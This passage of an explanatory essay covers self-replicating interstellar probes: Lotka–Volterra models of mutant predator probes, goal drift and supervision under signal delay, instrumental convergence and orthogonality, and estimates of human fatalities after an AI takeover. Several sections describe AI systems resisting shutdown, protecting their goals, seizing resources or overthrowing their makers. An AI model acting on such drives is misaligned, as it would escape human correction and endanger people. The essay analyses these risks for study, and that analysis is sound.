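Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutation would keep the number of probes down, because some mutants would start to consume other probes as a convenient source of refined parts.

Forgan tested the idea on a simulated network of 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the Galaxy. At each star he used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for foxes and rabbits. Leaving out the terms for travel between stars, they are

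$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b_R R\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right) - d_R R P, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b_P P R - d_P P.$$

$R$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators. Prey multiply at a rate $b_R$ until they approach $K$, the most the system can support, and predators eat them at a rate set by $d_R$. Predators multiply only by eating, at a rate set by $b_P$, and otherwise die off at a rate set by $d_P$.

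The prey survived in every version that Forgan ran. When all the stars had the same properties, the two populations swung up and down and then settled. When he let the prey's growth rate differ from star to star, the swings continued. The prey settle at $R = d_P / b_P$, where the second equation balances. With Forgan's values, that is 1,000 prey probes per star, compared with a maximum of 20,000, so predators reduce the prey by about 95%.

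These values are illustrative, and some are odd. Forgan's prey take more than a million years to double even when food is plentiful and predators are absent, while Barlow's probes take a thousand. Forgan also gives every star an unlimited supply of raw material, which is reasonable for the modest populations in his simulation but means the model can't show what happens when a system runs out.

A bigger problem is that his predators starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutant probe would probably keep its ability to mine asteroids. With $x$ for the original probes and $y$ for the mutants, their equations are

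$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta x y - Bx, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta x y - \gamma y + A y + Bx.$$

The new term $Ay$ is the mutants' growth from ordinary resources, and $Bx$ is the low rate at which originals mutate. If $A$ is larger than the death rate $\gamma$, the mutants multiply even if they catch no originals. Once $y$ exceeds $(\alpha - B)/\beta$, the originals decline, and since $y$ keeps rising they never recover. The mutants replace them and keep growing exponentially, about as fast as the originals would have, so predation changes which kind of probe fills the Galaxy without limiting the number of probes.

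This is the worst case for anyone who shares a star system with such probes. In this model, a probe becomes a predator when it stops recognizing its relatives as "self" and starts treating them as material. Human satellites and factories were never "self," so only a separate rule could protect them. Nothing in the model suggests that this rule would be more likely to survive than the one that protected other probes.

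Chen and colleagues advise against adding a kill code that stops a probe from foraging once it no longer recognizes its own kind. They argue that linking foraging to recognition makes it more likely that a single mutation will damage both and produce a predator that can live only on the original probes. The population would then fluctuate or level off instead of growing exponentially. They count that as a failure because they assume that the makers want as many probes as possible, but makers who feared runaway copying might prefer a limited population.

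Wiley doubts that predators could catch their prey. Probes move outward at top speed, and one can hardly chase down another between stars, so mutants that arise behind the front never overtake it. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) repeat the argument in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*. It works for the front, but the colonies in Barlow's plan remain at their stars after the front has moved on, and predators would have plenty of time to reach them. Planets that the front passed long ago would then have predators nearby.

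### Whether rational machines would expand

All this assumes that someone wants to expand. Sergey Popov, in a 2026 article that Ivliev discusses at length, suggests that advanced civilizations may not want to. As they grow too complicated for their members to manage, they hand strategic decisions to AI. A rational AI will not pursue spreading across the Galaxy if the main reasons for doing so are prestige and romance.

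Ivliev accepts the point about prestige but thinks that backups are a different matter. A civilization confined to one star could lose everything to a war, an engineered plague or a failure of its own AI. A small probe carrying archives, genomes and tools would insure against that for very little. He writes the condition for sending it as

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe that would end a civilization without backups, $V$ is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and $c$ is the cost of the backups. The cost does look tiny. One 10 kg probe a year at 1% of light speed carries about 7 parts in 100 million of the energy that humanity uses annually.

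The inequality overstates the case for backups, though. Instead of $p$, it should use the amount by which backups reduce the chance of losing everything, which may be much smaller because most of them might arrive broken or never restart anything. A backup that can rebuild an industry could also become the runaway that Sagan and Newman feared, and that expected loss belongs on the same side as $c$. Ivliev partly deals with this by keeping replication bounded. An archive that never copies itself easily satisfies the inequality, but whether a probe that can build factories does so depends on how well the limits on replication hold.

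If either Popov or Ivliev is right about most civilizations, humanity has little to fear from most visitors. In Popov's account civilizations send no probes, and in Ivliev's they send small machines that use few resources, avoid living worlds and spend much of their time dormant. The risk comes from civilizations that are exceptions. Ivliev argues that civilizations needn't share values, so it is implausible that all of them would refuse to send probes. By the same reasoning, it is implausible that all those that do send probes would show moderation.

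Ivliev summarizes a 2009 proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum for why the exceptions might not last: civilizations that expand too quickly may collapse, while sustainable ones spread slowly or not at all. This is plausible for a civilization whose parts depend on one another, but less so for self-copying probes, which Wiley describes as practically immune to the death of the society that sent them. Even if the settled interior ran out of material and fell apart, probes at the edge would still be arriving at untouched stars. Collapse would stop them only if the fast expanders failed before launching anything that could carry on alone.

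Michaud, a retired American diplomat who wrote about the ethics of interstellar probes in 2013, expects expansion to stop. He says that no human expansion has gone on unchecked and no technological programme continues indefinitely, so people might send a few probes and lose interest, as they did with the Apollo missions to the Moon. Readers replied that humans have settled nearly every habitable part of the Earth, and that stops and starts lasting centuries would be barely noticeable over millions of years. Unlike Apollo, a self-copying programme would need no further money once it had begun, so losing interest would not end it unless the makers had built in something like Barlow's question.

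Olson (2015) takes the argument about exceptions furthest in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*. He allows that most advanced civilizations may well stay at home, but argues that the few that expand as fast as they can will end up controlling essentially all the resources. If 999 civilizations each settled every star within 100 light-years, about 15,000 stars apiece, and one more took the rest of the Galaxy, the 999 would together hold 0.004% of the stars.

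Olson thinks this could also happen by accident. Someone could switch on a self-improving AI with poor safeguards and a crude goal such as "maximize performance", and nothing in that goal would confine it to its planet or its galaxy. He thinks Sagan and Newman's objection addresses a special case, a probe with instructions so primitive that it reproduces forever to no purpose. Competent makers would write better instructions, but they could still want all the matter they could get.

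His conclusion rests on the strong assumptions that the craft reproduce themselves and cross between galaxies at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that every species reaches the limits of technology so quickly that no latecomer can take territory from an earlier arrival. He also says that aggressive expansion must be rare to fit what astronomers see. He describes who would own most of the universe if such expanders existed, but does not estimate how likely they are to exist.

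Civilizations that stay at home send no probes, so expanding lineages would be much more common among visitors than among civilizations as a whole. But a lineage can expand across many stars without using up each one. Probes at the front of the expansion gain an advantage by copying themselves and moving on, while behind the front, where no empty stars are left, the advantage shifts to those that multiply most where they are. Humanity would therefore have more to fear from the descendants of a probe that stayed than from the one that first passed through.

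### Probes that humans might send

Michaud worries mainly about probes launched from Earth. A long journey would give the machine's intelligence time to connect data in new ways, and radiation might alter it, so the probe could arrive with different priorities from the ones it left with. This goal drift could happen even if the probe never copied itself. Michaud finds some comfort in the distance, since a machine that goes wrong at another star is far from us. He advises designers, above all, not to let such machines reproduce.

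The effect of the radio delay depends on what the probe is doing. A probe at a star 10 light-years away waits 20 years for the answer to a question. In that time, an industry that doubles every six months doubles 40 times and grows about a trillionfold. A 10-tonne factory would become 11 trillion tonnes of machinery, well under the mass of an asteroid belt. The table gives the growth during the wait for other cases.

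| Time to double | 4.25 light-years (Proxima) | 10 light-years | 100 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 130,000 times | 1.1 trillion times | more than any system could supply |
| 23.4 years (3% a year) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 370 times |
| 1,000 years | 1.006 times | 1.014 times | 1.15 times |

Earth could supervise a slow-growing factory even 100 light-years away, but signals would take too long to supervise a fast-growing one even at the nearest star, so any limits on it would have to be built in. The sensible rule would be for the probe to stop growing at a set size and wait for permission to continue. Barlow suggests that a probe finding complex life in a system could similarly report home and do nothing until it received a reply. If people lost control of machines within the Solar System, signal delay would not be the cause.

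Barlow and Wiley disagree about how intelligent the probes should be. Barlow thinks the work needs great skill within narrow limits but not human initiative, and that it might be wise to restrict the machines' intelligence even if smarter ones were available. Wiley wants a mind at least equal to a human's, which would notice when one of its offspring had gone wrong. He argues that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer, we shouldn't imagine it of advanced probes either. However, a reader of Michaud's essay who signs as Eniac argues that rules can be permanent only in a machine that isn't smart enough to understand and change its own programming. In Eniac's view, error correction would keep a simple replicator the same forever, while an intelligent one would deliberately redesign itself, with unpredictable results.

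Eniac seems to be right that intelligence gives probes a second way to drift, which checksums cannot prevent. An intelligent machine might also work to preserve its goals, but that would protect its makers only if the goals were right at launch. For a mission that only surveys and reports, Barlow's limited machine looks like the safer choice. A probe that has to deal with inhabitants would need more judgement, and its makers would have to accept a greater risk of drift.

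A chain of command could also spread errors. Barlow's colonies take instructions from the colony that launched them, and each of those nearest Earth would launch between 1,000 and 10,000 probes. If one such colony's program drifted, or if it received a false order, it could pass bad instructions to thousands of others whose programs were intact. Barlow acknowledges that allowing updates makes the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. But without updates, Earth could never correct a mistake it had made at the start.

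Sending people instead of machines wouldn't avoid the problem. Steve Bowers, another of Michaud's readers, observed that a colony is itself a self-reproducing machine, which could send out daughter colonies and might in time become aggressive. Eniac asked why anyone should trust our biological descendants more than the machines we build. A third reader couldn't think of a scenario in which a space-based AI and humanity would compete for resources, and expected the two to be partners or allies.

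Settled systems would have little reason to fight over ore, because moving it between stars would take far more energy than mining and refining more at home. They might compete for unclaimed stars, and a burst of growth in one system could alarm its neighbours. Suppose two systems are 10 light-years apart and each uses as much power as humanity does now. If one starts doubling its power use every six months, it will be using a million times as much before the other sees any change, and it will reach the full output of its star after 22 years. If the other starts growing at the same rate as soon as it sees this, it will get there ten years later. A fleet at 1% of light speed would take 1,000 years to cross, and the head start would be gone long before it arrived, so only weapons travelling at close to light speed could exploit the gap.

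The human-made probe most likely to compete with humanity is one whose descendants come back. If a probe traveled 100 light-years at Barlow's speed, spent a thousand years building a successor and sent it home, the round trip would take 21,000 years, about four times as long as people have been writing. Whoever lived in the Solar System by then would have had no part in choosing the successor's goals and might not recognize it as human-made.

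## Why a machine without malice might still take what humans need

Since the 2000s, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might take what humans need without malfunctioning or hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter. If they are right, the pessimist doesn't have to assume hostility to explain why a probe would not hold back for our sake.

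### A chess robot that steals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design would develop the same few tendencies. He illustrated this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Better software would improve its results, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. A careless rewrite might change its goal, so it also has a reason to spell out that goal and protect it. If someone switches it off, it can't play chess, so it will try to stop them. More computers, electricity and time would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to avoid hurting others in the process. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

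He also expected such machines to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles, and a self-improving machine would want to remove flaws like that before anybody exploited them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure. A probe alone between the stars would meet few agents able to exploit its inconsistencies, and Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that doesn't expect to be exploited loses little by staying inconsistent and saves some effort.

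Bostrom's paper turned the argument into two general theses, one about goals and one about means. Applied to the Solar System, the full argument needs four premises:

1. The machine has final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and it is good at finding means to them.
2. Intelligence alone does not ensure that those goals include human welfare.
3. For most goals, more energy and matter help, and they go on helping however much the machine already has.
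4. Taking the share that humans depend on gains the machine more than it costs.

Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence includes the claim that resources help with most goals. With mature technology, a machine could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. Self-copying probes would let it gather both with very little effort. Bostrom thinks that even a machine that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest other stars, both to compute better plans for that planet and to protect it. Valuing future resources less wouldn't necessarily stop the machine from expanding, because it would discount the resources it would spend launching a probe in 100 million years by the same factor as the resources that probe would gain.

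Bostrom had in mind a machine without serious rivals. A machine that starts late may find that others have already claimed everything within reach, and one that can't rule out other superintelligences faces strategic questions that he says nobody fully understands.

### Clever machines with strange goals

Bostrom's other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could have all of these skills and want only to count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

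Bostrom argues that a machine could plan superbly without seeing that it ought not to kill a planet for its sunlight, though many people first assume that any truly intelligent being would see this. He grants that there may well be moral facts, and that grasping them may even move an agent to act, but the machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

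Bostrom also replies that a strong enough standing desire could override any moral belief. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that this reply relies heavily on final goals being both stable and overwhelming. Human goals are seldom like that. If a machine's goals were more loosely connected and changed with experience, the argument would be weaker, though the goals would not necessarily change in our favour.

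The thesis is about what is possible. It removes one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence brings kindness, but it doesn't establish how likely an unkind machine is. Bostrom separately suggests that a machine that calculates pi is probably easier to build than one that shares human values, which is an engineering claim that needs its own evidence.

### Whether most goals call for more resources

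Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to have to the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, a philosopher, with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the same two claims. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If a machine wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first will delay the delivery.

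To test the idea, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. A function $D$ gives every way the world might turn out, $W$, a number for how well it satisfies the machine. The expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_W P_A(W)\, D(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the chance of ending up in $W$ if the machine does $A$. Gallow draws the values of $D$ at random, each independently of the others and all with the same average. For any two acts, the machine then turns out to be exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Taking all the sunlight and leaving some for Earth come out even.

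With more than two options, some weak biases appear. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. A wider spread makes an act likelier to come out best (and likelier to come out worst), so the machine leans towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds a bias towards choices that lead to further choices and, in many decisions, one towards keeping its present desires. He finds none towards survival, better technology or resources.

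The bias towards further choices may partly restore Bostrom's argument. In one of Gallow's examples, the machine can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, it waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because its favourite is probably one of the other nine. Similarly, if nine-tenths of a machine's possible plans began with building power stations, a machine with random desires would usually choose to build them, even though no single plan would be likelier than any other. Gallow compares only two acts at a time, which can't show this effect.

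Gallow answers that having more choices isn't the same as having more power. Suppose a machine can either take a safe exit or play Russian roulette, and every round it survives brings the same choice again. It will tend to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Killing off humanity might also leave it with fewer decisions to make, since agents constantly force decisions on one another. So the result depends on which decisions a real machine would face, and Gallow admits he has no natural way to assign probabilities to those.

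The random draw is a strange model of a goal because it gives every world an independent value. Knowing the value of a world with a million paperclips tells you nothing about the value of a world with a million and one. Recognizable goals have patterns, and "more is better" is a common one. Gallow has shown that rationality alone gives a machine little reason to seek resources. A stronger reason has to come from the machine's goals, and he concludes that finding out what those are will take empirical work. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* likewise ties the strength of the argument to the goals such systems are likely to have and to how rational they are.

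Even a machine that wants power may not want it enough to destroy anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it with a state, which can seek power without destroying all rival states, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about the people who live in them.

Researchers also disagree about whether rational machines would guard their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal. If that is right, rationality alone would not make a probe resist correction, but it also would not stop the probe's goals from drifting on a long voyage.

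### Goals that can be filled

If a machine's goal is to make $N$ copies of something, its score is $U = \min(x, N)$, where $x$ is the number it has made, so copies beyond $N$ add nothing. Barlow's plan of about one probe per star has a limit of this kind. If the goal is instead to make as many copies as possible, the score is $U = x$, which has no upper limit.

In a footnote, Bostrom warns that such goals may be less safe than they look. A machine instructed to make 32 paperclips makes them, then calculates a small chance that it has miscounted. Another check would slightly raise its chance of success. If none of its other goals count against checking, it will keep checking and gather more resources to do so.

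A very small competing concern would stop the repeated checking. Suppose the doubt starts at 1% and each check halves it. The thirtieth check improves the machine's chance of success by only about one part in 100 billion. If the machine gives even that much weight to something further checking would damage, it stops there. Bostrom's example therefore requires a machine with one goal and no other concerns.

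A machine could also settle for "good enough", such as a 99% chance of success. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he argues that such a machine might build another that works for it without limit, because that would also be good enough. But doing nothing would be good enough too, so the argument shows only that the first machine's restraint might not last.

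His commercial argument is stronger. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. Interstellar probes would be judged differently, because makers who want reports from other stars would have no reason to replace a probe that sends them while using few resources. The pressure to use more would come later, as probes copied themselves, if the lineages that used more spread faster than others.

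### The price of Earth's sunlight

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues against optimists who often reply that space is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the little that humans need. His main example is the energy it would give up by letting sunlight reach Earth.

Earth blocks a disc of light with area $\pi r^2$, where $r$ is its radius. By the time the Sun's light has travelled the distance $d$ to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$. Earth's share is therefore

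$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{6.4 \times 10^6\ \text{m}}{2 \times 1.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{m}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion. A machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that much of its income by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, and he might spend $77 on something he wanted, but the size of his fortune gives him no reason to hand it to you.

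This answer to the optimist is sound, because a machine that gives human lives no weight would give up nothing to protect them. But the answer applies only to a machine that wants nearly all the sunlight. While half of the sunlight is still uncollected, a machine can get more by putting its next collector almost anywhere.

Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would probably mean giving up more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Because the Sun is a wide disc in our sky, a shell of collectors halfway between the Sun and Earth would need a hole about 350,000 km in radius to keep the whole disc in view. That hole would take up 5.5 parts in a million of the shell. Collectors farther out could catch the light that missed Earth, but they would have to avoid sending their waste heat back toward Earth.

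Keeping people alive without keeping the planet would take much less energy. Yudkowsky estimates that all our bodies together run on 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in $10^{15}$ of the Sun's output. Growing food under lamps at 1% efficiency would raise that to two parts in $10^{13}$.

### Whether a slight concern would be enough

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated in 2023 how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans could take both the asteroids and Earth, and would consume the biosphere if it held more energy than was needed to collect it. Even if the AI left every living thing alone, he argues, humans would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun. It would also have a reason to remove people who had just built one superintelligence,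 because they might build another.

Soares's point about burning the biosphere for energy matters least. He recalls, without rechecking, that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. On that figure, the whole biosphere contains less energy than the Sun gives off in a millisecond, so it could be worth burning only for a machine that had not yet built much in space.

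Christiano accepted that AI might well kill billions of people, but he thought Soares had the reasons wrong. He estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Sparing us would mainly slow the machine down, because it would have to industrialize more carefully, and he guessed the delay would be about a month. With so little to gain or lose, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI spared us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they don't believe in and being fair to fictional characters. An AI might easily pick up some slight concern for the civilization that made it.

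Soares replied that he had only been describing what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but that a powerful one might satisfy that preference with an improved imitation of us. He also thought that making an AI care even slightly about actual people, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share our values. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether AIs will be indifferent, and much less about what an indifferent AI would do.

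In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supposes that AI systems with goals their developers never intended have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He estimates that sparing humans would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month, and would take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

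Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least some slight motive to keep people alive. This might come from their own preferences or from others who would reward them for it. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The machines might be too impatient to accept any delay, or they might be competing in an industrial race in which none of them could afford restraint. They might also never get round to it, as people and organizations often fail to do small, cheap things that they would quite like to do. Together, these figures give

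$$0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.7,$$

a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and suffices. After some adjustments, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Most of the rest of his 25% comes from the struggle for power itself, and from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people.

He calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and his answer is extremely sensitive to one guess, the chance of a slight motive. A reader who agreed with much of his reasoning put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. At 12%, with everything else unchanged, his answer falls from 70% to about 10%. No existing measurement can settle whose guess is closer.

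An AI that slightly prefers to spare humans may also be unwilling to make even a small sacrifice for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't fill 1% of the pantry with apples. Another reader, commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that if sparing Earth meant giving up a billionth of everything within reach, that could still be an entire galaxy. Greenblatt answers that he means an agent that cares enough to give up a small share of its resources, however large they become.

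The disagreement is about the shape of the machine's utility function. Let $R$ be the machine's resources, $c$ the share it would give up to spare us, and $h$ the value it places on our survival. If it values resources in direct proportion, so that $U = R + h$, it spares us only when

$$h > cR.$$

If every doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, so that $U = \ln R + h$, it spares us when

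$$h > -\ln(1-c) \approx c,$$

no matter how rich it is. The optimist's point about the size of space has some force here after all. To a machine with diminishing returns and a little concern for humans, each new star makes Earth's sunlight easier to give up. The size of space does nothing for us if $h$ is zero, and it doesn't help with a machine that values every watt equally, because Earth's sunlight is the same number of watts however many other stars the machine owns.

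A machine that doesn't care about humans might still spare them for a while out of caution. If it isn't sure what it will want later, it has a reason to avoid destroying things it can't restore, which fits Gallow's bias towards keeping choices open. A living planet with a civilization on it is hard to replace. The same caution would push the machine to collect sunlight quickly, because the Sun turns more than four million tonnes of its mass into radiation every second and nobody can get it back. Leaving a gap in its collectors for Earth's sunlight would satisfy both concerns and lose the machine very little energy. But this protection would last only until the machine was sure it had learned all it needed from us, and it might decide that good records and a few samples were enough.

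Even if the machines spared humanity, people might be left with little. Greenblatt notes that machines with only a very slight motive to spare people might keep them in shelters while boiling the oceans, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of the machines' resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a gentler version, in which a superintelligence looks after humanity as well as possible within a fixed allotment of resources.

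The argument shows that a machine could ruin us without malice. If it has open-ended goals, gives humans no weight and can take nearly everything, it will take what we live on unless it has some other reason to hold back. This conclusion depends most on the assumption that it gives humans no weight, because it would have to give up so little to spare us that almost any concern for us could change the outcome. The next most important assumption is that its goals are open-ended, since an indifferent machine with modest needs might never compete with us.

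### The Sun as raw material

A machine might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. The Sun contains more than 99% of the Solar System's mass, and a civilization that wanted as many computers as possible might prefer to build with that mass instead of letting it burn. The energy needed to pull the Sun apart is roughly

$$\frac{GM^2}{R_\odot} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{41}\ \text{J},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass and $R_\odot$ its radius. The Sun takes about 32 million years to radiate that much. Fusion could supply it much faster, since a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms off the Sun's surface. Nobody knows how to build the equipment.

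This would be far worse for Earth than a swarm of collectors. If a machine finished the job in 10,000 years and only a tenth of the energy escaped as waste heat, that heat would be more than a hundred times the Sun's present output. Earth would also drift away once the Sun had lost enough of its mass.

The machine would have to shield the planet, hold it in place or move it, and light it artificially, because leaving a gap would not be enough to spare us. Matching Earth's present sunlight with fusion would use about 270 kg of hydrogen a second, or one part in 50 billion of the Sun over five billion years. A machine with a slight concern for humans could easily give up that much hydrogen, but it would also have to carry out a large engineering project on our behalf. Greenblatt's worry that the machine might never get round to helping us is therefore more serious.

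### When the machine is a visitor

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt were all writing about AI that people build on Earth. An interstellar visitor has many more places to go. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so an expanding lineage could leave the Solar System alone and give up at most one part in 100 billion of them. Earth's share of the Sun's light is 45 times larger than that. A visitor whose goal can be fully met should find it easy to go elsewhere. But a lineage that wants every star would still want ours, however many others it had.

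The probe that arrives may also see the choice differently from the lineage as a whole. It has used up its fuel braking, and until it refuels or builds a successor, it can draw only on the Solar System's resources. Even so, it could take what it needed from the asteroids without taking Earth's sunlight.

An interstellar probe would not have been trained on human values. Christiano expects an AI to care a little about us partly because we would have made it and dealt with it, but we would have done neither with a machine from another star. It could still respect whoever already lives in a place. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that AI systems might absorb such a norm from human culture, and that it would protect hypothetical octopus people just as well as humans. We would be the aliens to a visiting probe, so our safety would depend on whether its makers had a similar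 norm and managed to pass it on.

Greenblatt gives about an 8% chance that AIs would actively want to kill or change people and cause mass deaths as a result, mainly because humans feature so heavily in their training. A machine that had never heard of us would have no such motive.

Bostrom thinks that an artificial mind could be far less like us than a biological alien, which would have evolved and so might care about injury, offspring or its reputation. But a probe's makers may well have evolved, and they wouldn't pick its mind at random from all possible minds. If they could set its goals reliably, the probe would have the goals they chose. If they had copied one of their own minds into it, it might share some of their motives, though Bostrom warns that copying and later upgrades could corrupt them. A probe sent by a machine that had overthrown its makers would be a worse prospect, because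 those makers had failed to control what they built.

Impatience should be less of a problem with a visiting probe. If it had already travelled for 10,000 years, taking another year to industrialize without wrecking Earth would lengthen its mission by 0.01 percent. But if it were racing another lineage of probes to the next star, that year might decide which arrived first.

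## Optimism and pessimism about how machines would regard humans

Even a little concern for humans could lead a powerful machine to spare us, so a lot depends on whether a visiting machine would have any. Nobody has met one, so people argue from evolution, human history and the way we treat weaker creatures. Optimists expect goodwill, or at least peace, because they think old civilizations have outgrown aggression or that a living planet is too interesting to destroy. Others say that machines want different things than we do, or that they may need us.

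### Whether old civilizations outgrow aggression

Carl Sagan and William Newman feared runaway probes but were hopeful about the civilizations themselves. Baum and colleagues cite them for the idea that refusing to cooperate is dangerous in the long run, so any civilization that has lasted long enough to explore the Galaxy has probably lost its aggressive habits.

In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (2026) makes a bolder version of this argument. A home planet loses control of its colonies almost as soon as it founds them, and they may eventually become stronger than it is. It can then survive only by cooperating with neighbours who will help defend it. Cooperation would spread like a useful gene until hostile civilizations were rare. Borisenko calls Stephen Hawking's comparison of alien contact to colonial conquest a primitive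 extrapolation from human politics, arguing that plunder wouldn't cover the cost of transport and that civilizations light-years apart share no resource they could fight over.

The point about transport doesn't apply once a probe has arrived, because the probe can use ore where it finds it. The evolutionary argument is better, but it explains good behaviour between parties that can punish each other, and humanity can't punish anyone at another star. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, for example, European powers peacefully agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no Africans took part. Borisenko's peaceful network might not regard humans as peaceful, either. Borisenko counts a young civilization that thinks it is alone and expands carelessly as a failure, and expects the network to destroy self-replicating probes, so the network could treat humans who launched such probes as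 aggressors.

The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that aliens would be civilized. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), he argues that all living things have presumably evolved to compete for resources that are sometimes scarce, so the best guess is that even a species that controls a great deal still has a strong urge to survive and reproduce. If humans found a weaker species on a rich planet nearby, our leaders would talk of peaceful intentions and many people would mean it, but he thinks it would be rash to bet against our eventually colonizing the planet.

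Some people reply that an advanced civilization would have no use for anything we own. Kent answers that great empires have often taken small, unpromising territories because it was so easy. He suggests that even if the rulers of Sirius never sent a battle fleet, three bored undergraduates with borrowed lab equipment might want a holiday project. The energy required supports Kent's argument. Accelerating Hein's 260-tonne probe to 1% of light speed takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in three billionths of a second, so a civilization that ran on a whole star could let its students decide to launch one.

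Kent's argument from evolution is weaker for a machine than for its makers, because a designed probe has no urge to multiply unless somebody gives it one or many generations of copying select for it. Kent also accepts that cooperation may have prevailed across the Galaxy, and says that if anyone is out there "we had better hope so".

*SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of that year's research, reports that Caballero estimated how common hostile civilizations are from humanity's record of warfare, and that Taylor published a rebuttal of the method. It is hard to see how any such method could work, because human wars show how often humans fight, and we can't tell from one species how much species differ.

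### Whether a living planet is worth keeping

A visitor might value Earth as a biologist values a rainforest. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues that a wise machine would preserve other species as insurance, even if it weren't kind, because they may have qualities that it could lose and never recreate, such as the experience of having a body. This is one of eight principles that Van Belle thinks a sentient superintelligence might hold. He admits that no empirical evidence supports them, but he has high confidence in the insurance principle and low confidence that morality rises with sentience.

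He is also highly confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs first. The two principles are compatible, but together they give humans little assurance, because insuring against the loss of a species doesn't require keeping every member alive. A visitor might keep a few thousand of us for that purpose.

Another of his high-confidence principles is "recurprocity", by which a machine treats weaker beings well in the hope that its own stronger successors will do the same for it. This works only if the successors' behaviour depends on what the machine did. A probe that writes its successor's goals can make good treatment of itself one of them, without having to treat weaker beings well.

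Earth would also be more valuable to a probe if living planets were very rare than if it were one specimen among many. But rarity would also mean fewer places where species that build probes could have evolved, and so fewer probes to value Earth. A probe that came for the biosphere might care more about whales and forests than about humans, who are destroying parts of it.

### Whether machines want different things

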